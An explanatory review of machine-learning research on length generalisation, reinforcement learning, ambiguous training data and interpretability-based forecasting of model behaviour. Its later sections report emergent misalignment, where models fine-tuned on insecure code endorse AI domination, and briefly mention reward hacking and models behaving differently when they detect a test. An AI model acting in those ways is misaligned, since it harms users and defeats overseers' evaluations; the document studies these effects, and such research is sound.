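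Some results fit the theory poorly, though none clearly contradicts it. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary addition is outside the class of tasks their theorem covers, yet Nogueira and colleagues had some success extending it from 30 digits to 60. The theorem guarantees success on tasks inside the class but doesn't rule it out on others, and the format of the sums makes a large difference. Huang and colleagues also cite Chang and Bisk (2024), who found limits on how well transformers extend counting, even though counting is the basic operation of C-RASP. The theory also covers only transformers that number their positions in a simple way or not at all, and many current language models use other schemes.

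### Does the model look at the right inputs?

Accuracy on longer inputs shows whether a rule failed, but not why, so *Attend or Perish* also checks the model's attention. For every symbol of the correct output, the generator records which earlier symbols a solver needs to produce it. For example, if a code translates E as 0 and the next letter to translate is E, the solver needs only that letter and the code's entry for E. The researchers then estimated how much of the model's attention, combined across all its layers, went to the symbols it needed.

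They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, on each of six tasks. These fine-tuned models are more informative here than models with the same architecture trained from scratch, which had mostly failed to master even the short versions.

| Task | Accuracy, familiar lengths | Accuracy, longer | Attention on needed symbols, familiar lengths | Attention on needed symbols, longer |
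|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting upwards | 100% | 66% | 44% | 38% |
| Flip-flop memory | 100% | 99% | 19% | 15% |
| Reversing a string | 96% | 54% | 8% | 4% |
| Long addition | 97% | 2% | 14% | 8% |
| Translating with a code | 100% | 0% | 17% | 4% |
| Long multiplication | 86% | 0% | 4% | 3% |

On longer problems, attention to the needed symbols fell in every task. It fell especially far in translation with a code, where accuracy dropped from 100% to zero. This suggests that the model had a method that worked at familiar lengths but could no longer find the right entries when problems got longer.

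However, attention tends to spread out as inputs get longer, whether or not the model makes mistakes, so it is better to compare right and wrong answers on the longer inputs. When reversing strings, the model gave the needed symbols 4.6% of its attention in right answers and 2.4% in wrong ones. For counting, the figures were 41% and 37%. Length could still explain these gaps, because the wrong answers may have come mostly from the longest inputs. On the flip-flop task, the needed symbols got more attention in wrong answers (38%) than in right ones (19%), so those errors must have some other cause, though fewer than 1% of answers were wrong.

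The flip-flop result is also surprising given the theory, since C-RASP can't express this kind of memory. The fine-tuned model was trained on sequences of 10 commands and scored 99.2% on sequences of 11 to 100. But the model only has to predict a single bit, so guessing gives 50%, whereas Huang and colleagues counted a string as correct only if the model was right at every position. *Born a Transformer* would also lead us to expect a high score with occasional errors.

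The attention score isn't enough to confirm that a right answer came from the right method. The string-reversing model got 96% of familiar problems right with only 8% of its attention on the needed symbols. Attention to other symbols may be harmless if the network doesn't use the information it collects from them, and the score leaves out the part of each layer that processes each position separately. The score is more useful for ruling out the intended procedure, because a model that puts no attention on a symbol it needs can't be carrying out that procedure.

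### Longer word problems and reinforcement learning

All these models learned from correct outputs. Reinforcement learning only rewards a model's own attempts, so the model might learn to solve problems longer than any it has seen solved. Zhang and colleagues tested this in the staged-training experiments introduced at the start. Half of the small model's pre-training problems needed 8 to 10 operations, and none needed more than 10.

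The results depend on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is already 99.9%. If training raises the success rate to 90%, pass@1 rises to 90% and pass@128 barely changes. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model has become more reliable at something it could already do. A rise in pass@128 is better evidence of a new ability. But a problem the model solves in 0.01% of attempts has a pass@128 of only about 1%, so even a large rise can come from making very rare solutions more common.

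Zhang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to four copies of the model, each with practice problems from a different range of difficulty.

| Operations in the practice problems | Relation to pre-training | Reward during practice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Inside the range | Levelled off |
| 9 to 12 | Across the boundary | Rose |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond it | Rose |
| 17 to 20 | Far beyond it | Levelled off |

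Within the pre-training range, practice raised only pass@1. This is weak evidence for sharpening, because the pre-trained model's pass@128 was already close to 100% and had almost no room to improve.

Before reinforcement learning, the model sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost never solved those with 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, by up to 42% across both groups. The gain on problems with 15 to 20 operations is the clearest case of length generalisation in the study, because neither pre-training nor reinforcement learning had included problems that long.

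Practice on problems with 17 to 20 operations didn't work because reinforcement learning needs some successes. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, six in this study, and strengthens the ones that earn more reward. If all six fail, there is nothing to strengthen. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore give no training signal.

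The benefit of reinforcement learning also depended on how many hard problems the model had seen in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of problems near the top of the pre-training difficulty range and found that reinforcement learning helped most when this share was 20%. At that share, it raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points. When the share was higher, the model started out better and gained less.

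### How much exposure a new setting needs

With only 1% exposure to a second story setting in pre-training, a model learned to solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations, but this finding needs some qualification. Pre-training covered the main setting at every difficulty from 2 to 20 operations, but included the second setting only in problems with two operations. The model then practised on both settings equally, again at every difficulty.

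So a small number of very simple examples can be enough to connect new words to a familiar method, provided that practice then includes the new setting. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues kept the share of simple examples at 1% and varied how much of the practice used the new setting. When the new setting made up no more than 1% of practice problems, the model barely improved on it. At 10%, the model's pass@128 in that setting rose by more than 76 points.

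The threshold is lower when the rare examples cover the full range of difficulty. In another experiment, the second setting again made up only 0.1% of pre-training, which had been too little before, but this time it included problems with up to 20 operations. The skill then carried over substantially, even when practice didn't include the second setting at all. The 1% figure therefore applies to one particular mixture of data, and there is no reason to expect the same percentage in a large language model.

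### An intermediate stage, and rewards for correct steps

Developers often add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The model still learns from worked solutions, but on a narrower set of problems. Zhang and colleagues mainly used problems with 11 to 14 operations for this stage. To compare mid-training fairly with reinforcement learning, they converted the compute each used into an equivalent number of training tokens and divided a fixed budget between them.

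The best division of the budget depended on the length of the problems. Spending 20% on reinforcement learning gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations. For problems with 15 to 20, spending 80% was better, and the researchers report an advantage of 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. But with budgets of 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems. Worked solutions seem to get a model started efficiently, but to matter less when there is enough computing power for a long search.

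Zhang and colleagues also changed what earned a reward. A reward for the final answer alone can strengthen faulty solutions that happen to end with the right number, a form of reward hacking. They therefore combined it with a score for the share of correct steps:

```
reward = α × (answer correct) + (1 − α) × (share of steps correct)
```

With α = 0.2, most of the reward came from the steps. A stricter version rewarded a correct answer only if every step was also right. Adding rewards for steps raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5%, and the solutions had fewer structural errors, such as steps that used the wrong quantities. But Zhang and colleagues count a solution as correct only if all its steps are right, so these rewards directly train part of what pass@1 measures. The gain is useful because more solutions were fully valid, but we can't tell from it how many more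 final answers were right.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or sharpen it?

The wider dispute is about whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills to large language models trained on web text. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises both sides. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning do much better than their base models on the first attempt, but that the base models often catch up when both get many attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes good solutions more likely. On the other side, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions separately, withheld their combination, and found that reinforcement learning could teach the models to combine them.

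Zhang and colleagues argue that each side is right about a different range of difficulty, which fits both findings. A model has little left to discover on standard mathematics and coding tests, which resemble what it has already seen in pre-training, and more on tasks designed to be new. But experiments on one small model can't show that this is why studies of large models disagree.

In 2026, Qu tested a related idea on three pretrained language models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, using two operations on five-digit strings. One operation moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds 3 to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. The models had to apply two to four operations in order, using both kinds. Like Zhang and colleagues, Qu examined what a model must be able to do before reinforcement learning can help, but this isn't a replication of their study because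 the task is different and the models had already trained on web text. The table gives the results for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1, before and after | pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Each operation separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| The same, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| The same, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |

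The model in the first row could carry out each operation perfectly, but it did not learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. After training on 100 combined examples, the model had a few successes, and reinforcement learning then raised both measures. After 300 examples, reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@1, which looks more like sharpening an ability the model already had. So reinforcement learning on the same task can appear to add ability or sharpen it, depending on where the model starts.

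Gemma-3-1B seemed to be an exception. It had also learned each operation only separately and solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu then found that, before reinforcement learning, the model could already solve 6 of the 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on. A score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a model can't solve a type of problem. The case also makes "new ability" hard to define, because the model could occasionally solve such problems before, yet going from almost never to about half the time is a large practical change.

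Another experiment complicates the idea of sharpening. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a base model of 4 billion weights with a version trained by reinforcement learning, on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the solutions but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

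The base model wrote 96% of each solution, which seems to fit the sharpening view, but the trained model made the crucial choices. A sampling method that favours solutions to which the base model already gives a high probability brought no consistent gain on these problems. Reinforcement learning had changed a small number of decisions, and sharpening the base model's existing probabilities didn't reproduce those changes.

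The order of training stages also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pre-training snapshot, but raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32 when the same snapshot was first trained on worked solutions. That earlier training had already raised pass@32 by a large amount, so it may explain part of the apparent limit of reinforcement learning.

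The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model solve longer problems than it has seen solved, and can turn very rare successes into common ones, but it needs some successes to begin with. On problems the model can already solve within a modest number of attempts, it mostly improves reliability. Controlled experiments support these conclusions well for small models on arithmetic and string tasks. They don't establish how far a large model could go by repeatedly practising on problems just beyond its reach and moving to harder ones as it improves. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a procedure, but their own experiments used a fixed range of problems in each run.

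## When training data fit two rules, which one does the model follow?

Suppose a model has to output one number from a list, and every training list is in ascending order. For the list 2, 5, 9, the correct output is 9. The rules "output the largest number" and "output the last number" both score 100% on these lists, and adding more ascending lists would not distinguish them. The list 9, 2, 5 would, because the first rule gives 9 and the second gives 5.

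Training lists that are always in ascending order are ambiguous, like the word problems that always asked for the last quantity. Researchers also build ambiguous data on purpose. They train models on it until accuracy is almost perfect, then test them on inputs where the rules give different answers, so a "wrong" answer doesn't mean the model lacks ability.

### Word order or sentence structure

The best-studied case is a grammar exercise in which the model turns a statement into a yes/no question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" should become "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this answer. A word-order rule moves the first auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "doesn't", to the front. A structural rule, the correct one in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary to the front.

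The two rules turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into different questions. The word-order rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the structural rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) trained six-layer transformers from scratch on questions that fit both rules. The training data could also include statements that the model only had to copy. These statements don't show which auxiliary to move, so the question task stayed ambiguous, but the kind of statement the models copied strongly affected which rule they learned.

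In a centre-embedded statement, a clause separates the subject from its verb, as "who doesn't sing" does in the second example. In a right-branching statement, the clause comes at the end, like "that do wait" in the first. The researchers trained 50 models on each kind of data, each from a different seed, and every model answered all the ordinary test questions correctly. When the data had no statements to copy, or only right-branching ones, no model learned the structural rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, most models did.

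Qin and colleagues explain this by what a model needs in order to predict the next word. Nearby words are usually enough in a right-branching sentence, but in a centre-embedded one the model has to connect a verb to a subject several words back. It can do this more efficiently if it represents the sentence's structure, and it can then use the same representation to form questions.

A second task, changing verbs from past to present tense, gave similar results. In "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled", a model can make the verb agree with the subject (smiles) or with the nearest noun (smile). When only 5% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, most models did worse than chance on right-branching sentences where the two nouns differed in number. As the share rose to 50%, most models came to make the verb agree with the subject in both kinds of sentence.

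Mixing the two kinds of statement made training unstable. Accuracy on ordinary questions remained perfect, but in many runs accuracy on questions that separate the rules kept rising and falling. The researchers measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Runs with little change ended near 0% or 100%, so those models consistently followed one rule. When 10% of the statements were right-branching, some stable runs ended near 0% and others near 100%. In an unstable run, the rule a researcher finds may depend on when training stops.

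The variety of sentence structures mattered too. The researchers kept 50,000 centre-embedded statements in the data but changed how many distinct grammatical structures those statements had.

| Distinct structures | Result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Training was stable, but models applied the structural rule only to structures they had seen |
| 5 to 20 | Accuracy swung during training and differed between seeds |
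| 50 or more | Models reliably committed to the structural rule |

Models trained on a mixture that favoured the word-order rule showed the same three stages, except that those with the most varied data settled on the word-order rule. So variety affected whether a model learned a general rule at all, and the type of sentence affected which rule it learned.

### The same data with 80 seeds

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting and trained for twice as long. Average accuracy, measured by the structural rule, jumped from near zero to about 80% when centre-embedded sentences reached 10% of the mixture. Some models scored 0% and the others between 80% and 100%, so few resembled the average. Models were more likely to learn the structural rule when the share of centre-embedded sentences was larger, but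 some learned the word-order rule even when all the copied statements were centre-embedded.

Adding layers made individual models more consistent. When 90% of the training sentences were centre-embedded, three-layer models clustered around 70%, so they followed neither rule reliably. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Zhao and colleagues also found two groups in the models' loss, so the split wasn't an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong.

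A researcher who trains only a few models can easily miss one of the groups. If one seed in ten leads to the less common rule, there is a 73% chance that three runs will all produce the more common one. The researcher might then conclude that the training data always lead to that rule, when they only make it more likely.

### Simplicity, the amount of data and chance

One possible explanation for a model's choice is simplicity bias, a tendency to learn simple rules before complicated ones. To make predictions from this, we need a way to measure simplicity. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length, the number of bits needed to write down a rule and then correct its predictions on the training data:

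```
total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example
```

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and the extra bits are needed to correct for imperfect predictions. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and predicts perfectly. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total until there are 1,800 examples, after which the intended rule needs fewer. The theory predicts that a network will switch rules at about this point.

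Marty and colleagues tested this by training networks to sort images of handwritten digits into low and high numbers. The digit's shape determined the answer, apart from some added noise, and its colour was a simpler but less reliable clue. In another version, small watermarks at the edge of the image predicted the answer better than the shape did, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use them. They calculated the dataset size at which each switch between rules should occur and compared it with the size at which trained networks switched. Across their experiments, the two had a correlation of 0.976.

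With more data, networks relied less on the colour shortcut and more on the digit's shape in one version, but less on the shape and more on the watermarks in the other. A network that relies on watermarks will fail on images with different ones, so a smaller dataset can sometimes produce a more robust model.

Because the researchers couldn't count the bits in a rule directly, they trained networks on one feature at a time, with the others shuffled, and added up the extra loss before each network had learned the feature. By this measure, a rule is "simple" if a particular kind of network learns it from few examples. The theory therefore predicts which feature a network will use when several are available, based on how quickly networks learn each one alone. It doesn't explain why some features are easier to learn.

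The theory also explains little about perfectly ambiguous data. If both rules predict every answer, neither has an extra penalty per example, and *N* drops out of the comparison. The model should then learn the simpler rule at every dataset size and with every seed. But in the question task, models trained on the same data with different seeds learned different rules. Perhaps the two rules are about equally simple for a six-layer transformer, so small random differences decide which one it learns, but the theory doesn't predict how often it will learn each. Marty and colleagues also found that real networks blend features near a switch, while their idealised learner uses one feature at a time.

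The variety of training data can matter more than the amount. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task in which a marker appears twice and the model must output the symbol that followed it the first time. In "p q M a r s M", the marker is "M" and the answer is "a". Every training sequence had as many filler symbols before the first marker as between the answer and the second marker, so the answer was always exactly halfway along and a model could find it by position without looking for the marker.

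The researchers proved that the variety of filler lengths decides which method a simplified one-layer transformer learns, even with unlimited training data. If a share *q*(ℓ) of the sequences has filler length ℓ, they measure variety by the ratio

```
R = largest value of q(ℓ)/ℓ, divided by the sum of q(ℓ)/ℓ over all lengths
```

*R* is 1 when every sequence has the same filler length, and about 0.14 when lengths from 10 to 19 are equally common. When *R* is below one threshold, the model learns to look for the marker and also succeeds on sequences where the two gaps differ. When *R* is above another threshold, the model relies on position and fails on some sequences where the gaps differ. Both thresholds shrink in proportion as the number of different markers grows.

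Description length is one way to understand this result. The simplified transformer has a separate code for every position, so the positional method needs a new entry for each filler length, while the marker method needs a new entry for each marker. The positional method's description therefore grows with the variety of filler lengths, and the marker method's grows with the number of markers. But the proof covers just one large training step on each of two sets of weights, so it is only a guide to what happens in longer training.

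The third possible explanation is chance, which accounts for the differences between seeds. With enough runs, a researcher can estimate how often each rule will appear. But chance can't explain why all 50 models trained without centre-embedded sentences failed to learn the structural rule. The data and the network's design seem to determine how likely each rule is, and unless one rule is almost certain, which one a model learns depends on the seed.

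### Forecasting the rule from attention

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs could predict which rule it would follow on a new kind of input.

Researchers trained transformers to classify strings of brackets as true or false. Every label in the training data was consistent with both a counting rule, which accepts strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a nesting rule, which also requires every bracket to be properly paired.

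| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | True | True | Training |
| `())(((` | False | False | Training |
| `())(` | True | False | Test only |

The researchers trained 270 models with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three settings of weight decay, including none. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three data orders. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on unseen ordinary strings.

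Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on all 1,000 test strings, and 61 of them had one layer. Another 28, all with two or three layers, followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of the strings, but only three of them did so on every string. Only 53% of the models came within 20 percentage points of either extreme and stayed there, so Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as categorical seems too strong for this task.

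Unexpectedly, 18 of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay judged the test strings by the first bracket alone, answering "true" if it was an opening bracket and "false" if it was a closing one. This rule would fail on ordinary data, where half of the false strings also start with an opening bracket, and the models didn't use it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on the kind of strings they trained on. If so, a rule can't be ruled out just because it fits the training data badly, since a model may fall back on it when the inputs change.

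These results make it harder to call either rule the simplest. Weight decay, which people often describe as favouring simple solutions, pushed one-layer and three-layer models towards counting but two-layer models towards nesting. Chance also mattered, since changing only the starting weights or the data order could alter a model's score on the test strings by more than 90 points.

To make their forecast, the researchers recorded which brackets each head attended to from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. They called a position a violation if closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up to that point. In `())(((`, only the third bracket is a violation. A string with any violation can't be properly nested, but a model can compare totals without tracking violations. The researchers labelled a head "hierarchical" if its attention separated violations from other positions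 in at least 80% of the ordinary strings that contained both.

They predicted that a model with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule on most test strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so the prediction missed them.

The researchers also compared several ways of ranking models by how likely they were to follow the nesting rule. The table gives the chance that each method ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5. In the last column, the ranked models had a combination of depth and weight decay that none of the models used to fit the method had.

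| Information used | Familiar settings | Unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already trained and tested similar models, those models' settings are a better guide than attention to which rule a new model will follow. Attention becomes useful when the settings are new. The general statistics didn't measure nesting, yet they predicted the rule slightly better than the hierarchical heads did, so a good forecast didn't require understanding what a particular head was doing.

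The researchers also tried this on 79 models trained on the question task, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. They looked for a head in the first three layers that attended strongly to the main clause's auxiliary on ordinary sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the structural rule on new sentences. This is modestly higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the published figures imply is about two thirds.

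### When the forecast works but the explanation fails

One explanation for the bracket results is that the model rejects badly nested strings because its hierarchical heads find the violations. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention equally over all the brackets. If the explanation is right, models with this change should follow the nesting rule less often.

Models with one type of hierarchical head did. These heads always attended more to violations. A second type attended to violations only when the string ended with more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. When the researchers flattened attention in models with the second type, the models followed the nesting rule more often. So although this attention pattern was a sign that a model followed the nesting rule, it apparently made the model less likely to do so.

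This reversal appeared when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the test strings, which a real forecast can't use. But when they classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, flattening attention tended to make models follow the nesting rule less, whichever type of head they had. On the test strings, a quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending to violations, which may explain part of the difference.

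The question task is a cleaner example, because removing the attention patterns of the heads used for the forecast changed the average result by less than one percentage point. The heads helped predict which rule a model followed, but they didn't seem necessary for following it.

A forecast can succeed in this way if the pattern and the behaviour have a common cause. Li and colleagues compare this to the link geneticists have found between red hair and responses to painkillers. Hair colour helps to predict the response, but dyeing someone's hair won't change it. Similarly, learning to represent nesting may leave several traces in a network, only some of which affect its answers. Researchers can use any of these traces to predict the model's behaviour, but to change it they need one that affects the answers.

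Flattening attention could greatly change behaviour on the test strings, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary bracket strings by only 0.6% on average. The sizes of the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but not on new ones. A researcher who experimented only with familiar strings could therefore wrongly conclude that a mechanism doesn't matter.

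Ambiguous data can also make a model's internals ambiguous. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that becomes active for these people could represent "doctor" or "male". If it represents "doctor" and makes the model choose masculine words, the model is inferring gender from profession, but if it represents "male", the model may just be conveying the gender given in the sentence. Examples like those in training can't show which the neuron represents. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretations should yield predictions that could turn out wrong, which here would mean testing the neuron on female doctors and on men with other jobs.

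### Predicting a task from short inputs

Acelas turned this kind of prediction into a public challenge. The model is a three-layer transformer that adds two binary numbers of one or two digits on 9-token inputs. On 24-token inputs, with numbers of up to seven digits, it does a different but related task. Participants get the model's weights and must predict its answers on the long inputs. They may run the model only on the short inputs and may not calculate by hand what its layers would do with the long ones.

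Acelas trained the model on both lengths, so the training data weren't ambiguous, and the model answered more than 99.9% of problems correctly. What participants can observe is ambiguous, because ordinary addition fits every short answer. Solving the challenge would show that someone can detect a change of behaviour from a network's weights without triggering it. Acelas had made only preliminary attempts and warned that the challenge might be beyond current tools.

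Another challenge has five hidden exceptions. The model copies symbols in one fixed way on more than 99.999% of possible inputs and in other ways on the rest. A test of 1,000 random inputs would have less than a 1% chance of including an exception, so it would almost always give this model the same score as a model with no exceptions.

### The argument from equal scores

Cases like these support the argument by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues that models with equal test scores can behave differently in other situations, so testing alone cannot show that a model is safe. Because developers shape a model's behaviour mainly by choosing its training data, they conclude that developers need to understand how data shape a network's internal structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations.

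They argue that the problem could remain even if the intended behaviour were the only one to fit the data perfectly. In a theory of Bayesian learning that applies to neural networks, the approximate cost of a solution is

```
cost = n × loss + λ × log n
```

where *n* is the number of examples and λ measures the complexity of the solution. A simple solution with a slightly higher loss can have the lower total cost until *n* is large enough. For instance, if its loss is higher by 0.01 and its λ is lower by 50, it wins up to about 54,500 examples. A model might then learn a simplified version of what its developers wanted. The formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner and may not hold for ordinary training, though Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers moved from a simpler solution to a more complex one in the way it suggests.

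They also discuss two objections. The first is that developers may not need a theory, because trial and error has worked well so far. They answer that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they worked at extreme pressures and temperatures. The second is that networks may be too complicated to understand well enough. They accept that this is possible but think recent progress in interpretability makes it worth trying to understand them. The steam engine analogy shows that theory can become necessary, but not that AI has reached that point.

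Two papers describe the underlying problem in general terms. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, shows that if a model can behave differently when it detects a test, a finite set of behavioural tests can identify only a class of rules that agree on the tested cases. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, start from a counting argument that applies to any learner.

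Suppose an unknown function takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. We learn that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. The obvious guess is that it returns its input, which would give 0 for 0. But this formula fits just as well:

```
f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), modulo 19
```

At 4, 8 and 11, one of the brackets is zero, so the formula returns the input. At 0, it returns 9. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit the three observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. More observations reduce the number of functions that fit, but for any input we haven't observed, every answer remains equally common among them. So no amount of data can distinguish two rules that differ only on unobserved inputs.

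Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same counting to a series of problems and show that, without some further assumption, past problems provide no information about the next one.

### Why fitting rules are not equally likely

The counting argument gives every fitting function equal weight, but training must strongly favour some over others. The network that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the table got nearly all the other sums right. If every fitting function had been equally likely, the network would have got fewer than 1% of those sums right.

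Ebtekar and colleagues give this reply themselves, arguing that successful learners favour functions that short programs can compute. They cite evidence that neural networks do so to some extent. For example, a disproportionate number of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute, so even a random search for weights that fit the data will tend to find these simpler functions. They acknowledge that nobody has shown whether this preference extends to all short programs, or how it affects practical training methods.

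A program's length also depends on the language it is written in, so with a suitable language, any preference can look like a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that we should measure length relative to the information and tools a learner already has. The results on question formation seem to fit this view, because a model that has learned to represent sentence structure in order to copy centre-embedded statements has less to learn before it can use the structural rule for questions.

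This reply explains why learning is possible, but the safety concern remains because a preference for short programs may favour a rule developers don't want. For ascending lists, "output the last number" is at least as easy to write as "output the largest number". Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that the same could happen with human values, because a rule that covers most cases may be much simpler than one that includes all the exceptions people care about.

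Adding lists such as 9, 2, 5 to the training data would penalise a model for following the last-number rule. Developers can do the same for any rival rule, but only if they have thought of that rule. Li and colleagues designed their bracket strings to show which of two rules a model followed, but 18 of their models followed a third rule.

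## Does good or bad behaviour trained in one place spread to others?

Fine-tuning data can be ambiguous too. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model to answer programming requests with code that contains hidden security flaws. The examples fit both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "give harmful answers". In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that models trained this way can pick up something like the broad rule. The models sometimes endorsed misogyny or domination by AI in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with bad medical, financial and sports advice.

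It is hard to find out what controls the spread in ordinary text, because nobody can say exactly how similar medicine is to finance. Askin and colleagues avoided this problem with their generated questions, each with one answer labelled "aligned" and another labelled "misaligned".

### Two synthetic worlds

The generator imitates two features of ordinary requests: their domain, such as medicine, and their task, such as summarising.

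Its basic unit is a step, which stands for a single idea, such as a symptom in a medical question. Each step has its own grammar and produces strings of two to five tokens, so the same step can look different each time. Step 4 might appear as "k r" in one prompt and "k m r" in the next. The model is never given the step's number and has to learn from recurring patterns which strings belong to the same step.

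A domain has 16 steps, with arrows between some of them and a probability for each arrow. To write a prompt, the generator follows the arrows at random for a walk of three to six steps, writes out each step using its grammar, and puts a task label in front. The task is a rule for choosing the answer from the walk. For example, in one task, the aligned answer for the walk 4, 25, 46 is the last step (46) and the misaligned answer is the first (4). The generator writes out the chosen step again using its grammar, so the model can't get the answer right just by copying tokens from the prompt.

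World 1 has 5 domains and 6 tasks, for 30 combinations, or cells. World 2 has 10 domains and 12 tasks, and two of its domains never appear in training. In both worlds, three domains share some of their steps and arrows with the first domain, each sharing fewer than the one before, so the researchers know how similar any two domains are.

They trained a network with the design of GPT-2 small from scratch, in three stages. Pre-training used both kinds of answer in every cell. The second stage used only aligned answers, again in every cell. The last stage used misaligned answers from a single cell, and it was very short: ten updates of 16 examples each in World 1, and eight in World 2. The measure of spread is

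```
Δv2 = share of misaligned answers after the last stage − share before it
```

Outputs that match neither answer count as incoherent, so a model that has merely broken down does not count as misaligned.

### Spread within a task and between tasks

In one World 1 experiment, the last stage used a task that depends on whether steps repeat. The table gives the rise in misaligned answers for each task, with the range across the five domains.

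| Task | Aligned answer | Misaligned answer | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique or repeated (trained) | First step that occurs once | First step that occurs more than once | 84 to 93 |
| Most or least frequent | Most frequent step | Least frequent step | 59 to 78 |
| Last or first | Last step | First step | 28 to 39 |
| Ends or middle | First and last steps | Middle step | 11 to 21 |
| Second or second-to-last | Second step, then the last | Second-to-last step, then the first | 11 to 21 |
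| Majority or minority | Step that fills over half the walk | First other step | About 0 |

Training on 160 examples from one domain was enough to change the model's answers to the trained task almost completely in all five domains, including one that had almost nothing in common with the first. Its answers to other tasks changed less, and for one task they hardly changed. The result was similar in World 2 when the trained task was "last or first". Misaligned answers to that task rose by 37 points on average, and by 21 to 37 points in the two domains the model had never seen.

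Askin and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to shared methods, because the tasks that changed most also select a step by its position or by counting. The rules of their own experiment make this explanation doubtful. No arrow leads from a step back to itself, so a single step can rarely fill more than half of a walk. When none does, the majority task uses the last step as the aligned answer and the first as the misaligned one, just as "last or first" does. The two tasks therefore have the same answers on nearly every walk, yet in World 1 one rose by at least 28 points and the other barely moved. In World 2, training on "last or first" raised the majority task by no more than 5 points. How the network represents a task, perhaps through its label, seems to matter as well as the task's rule.

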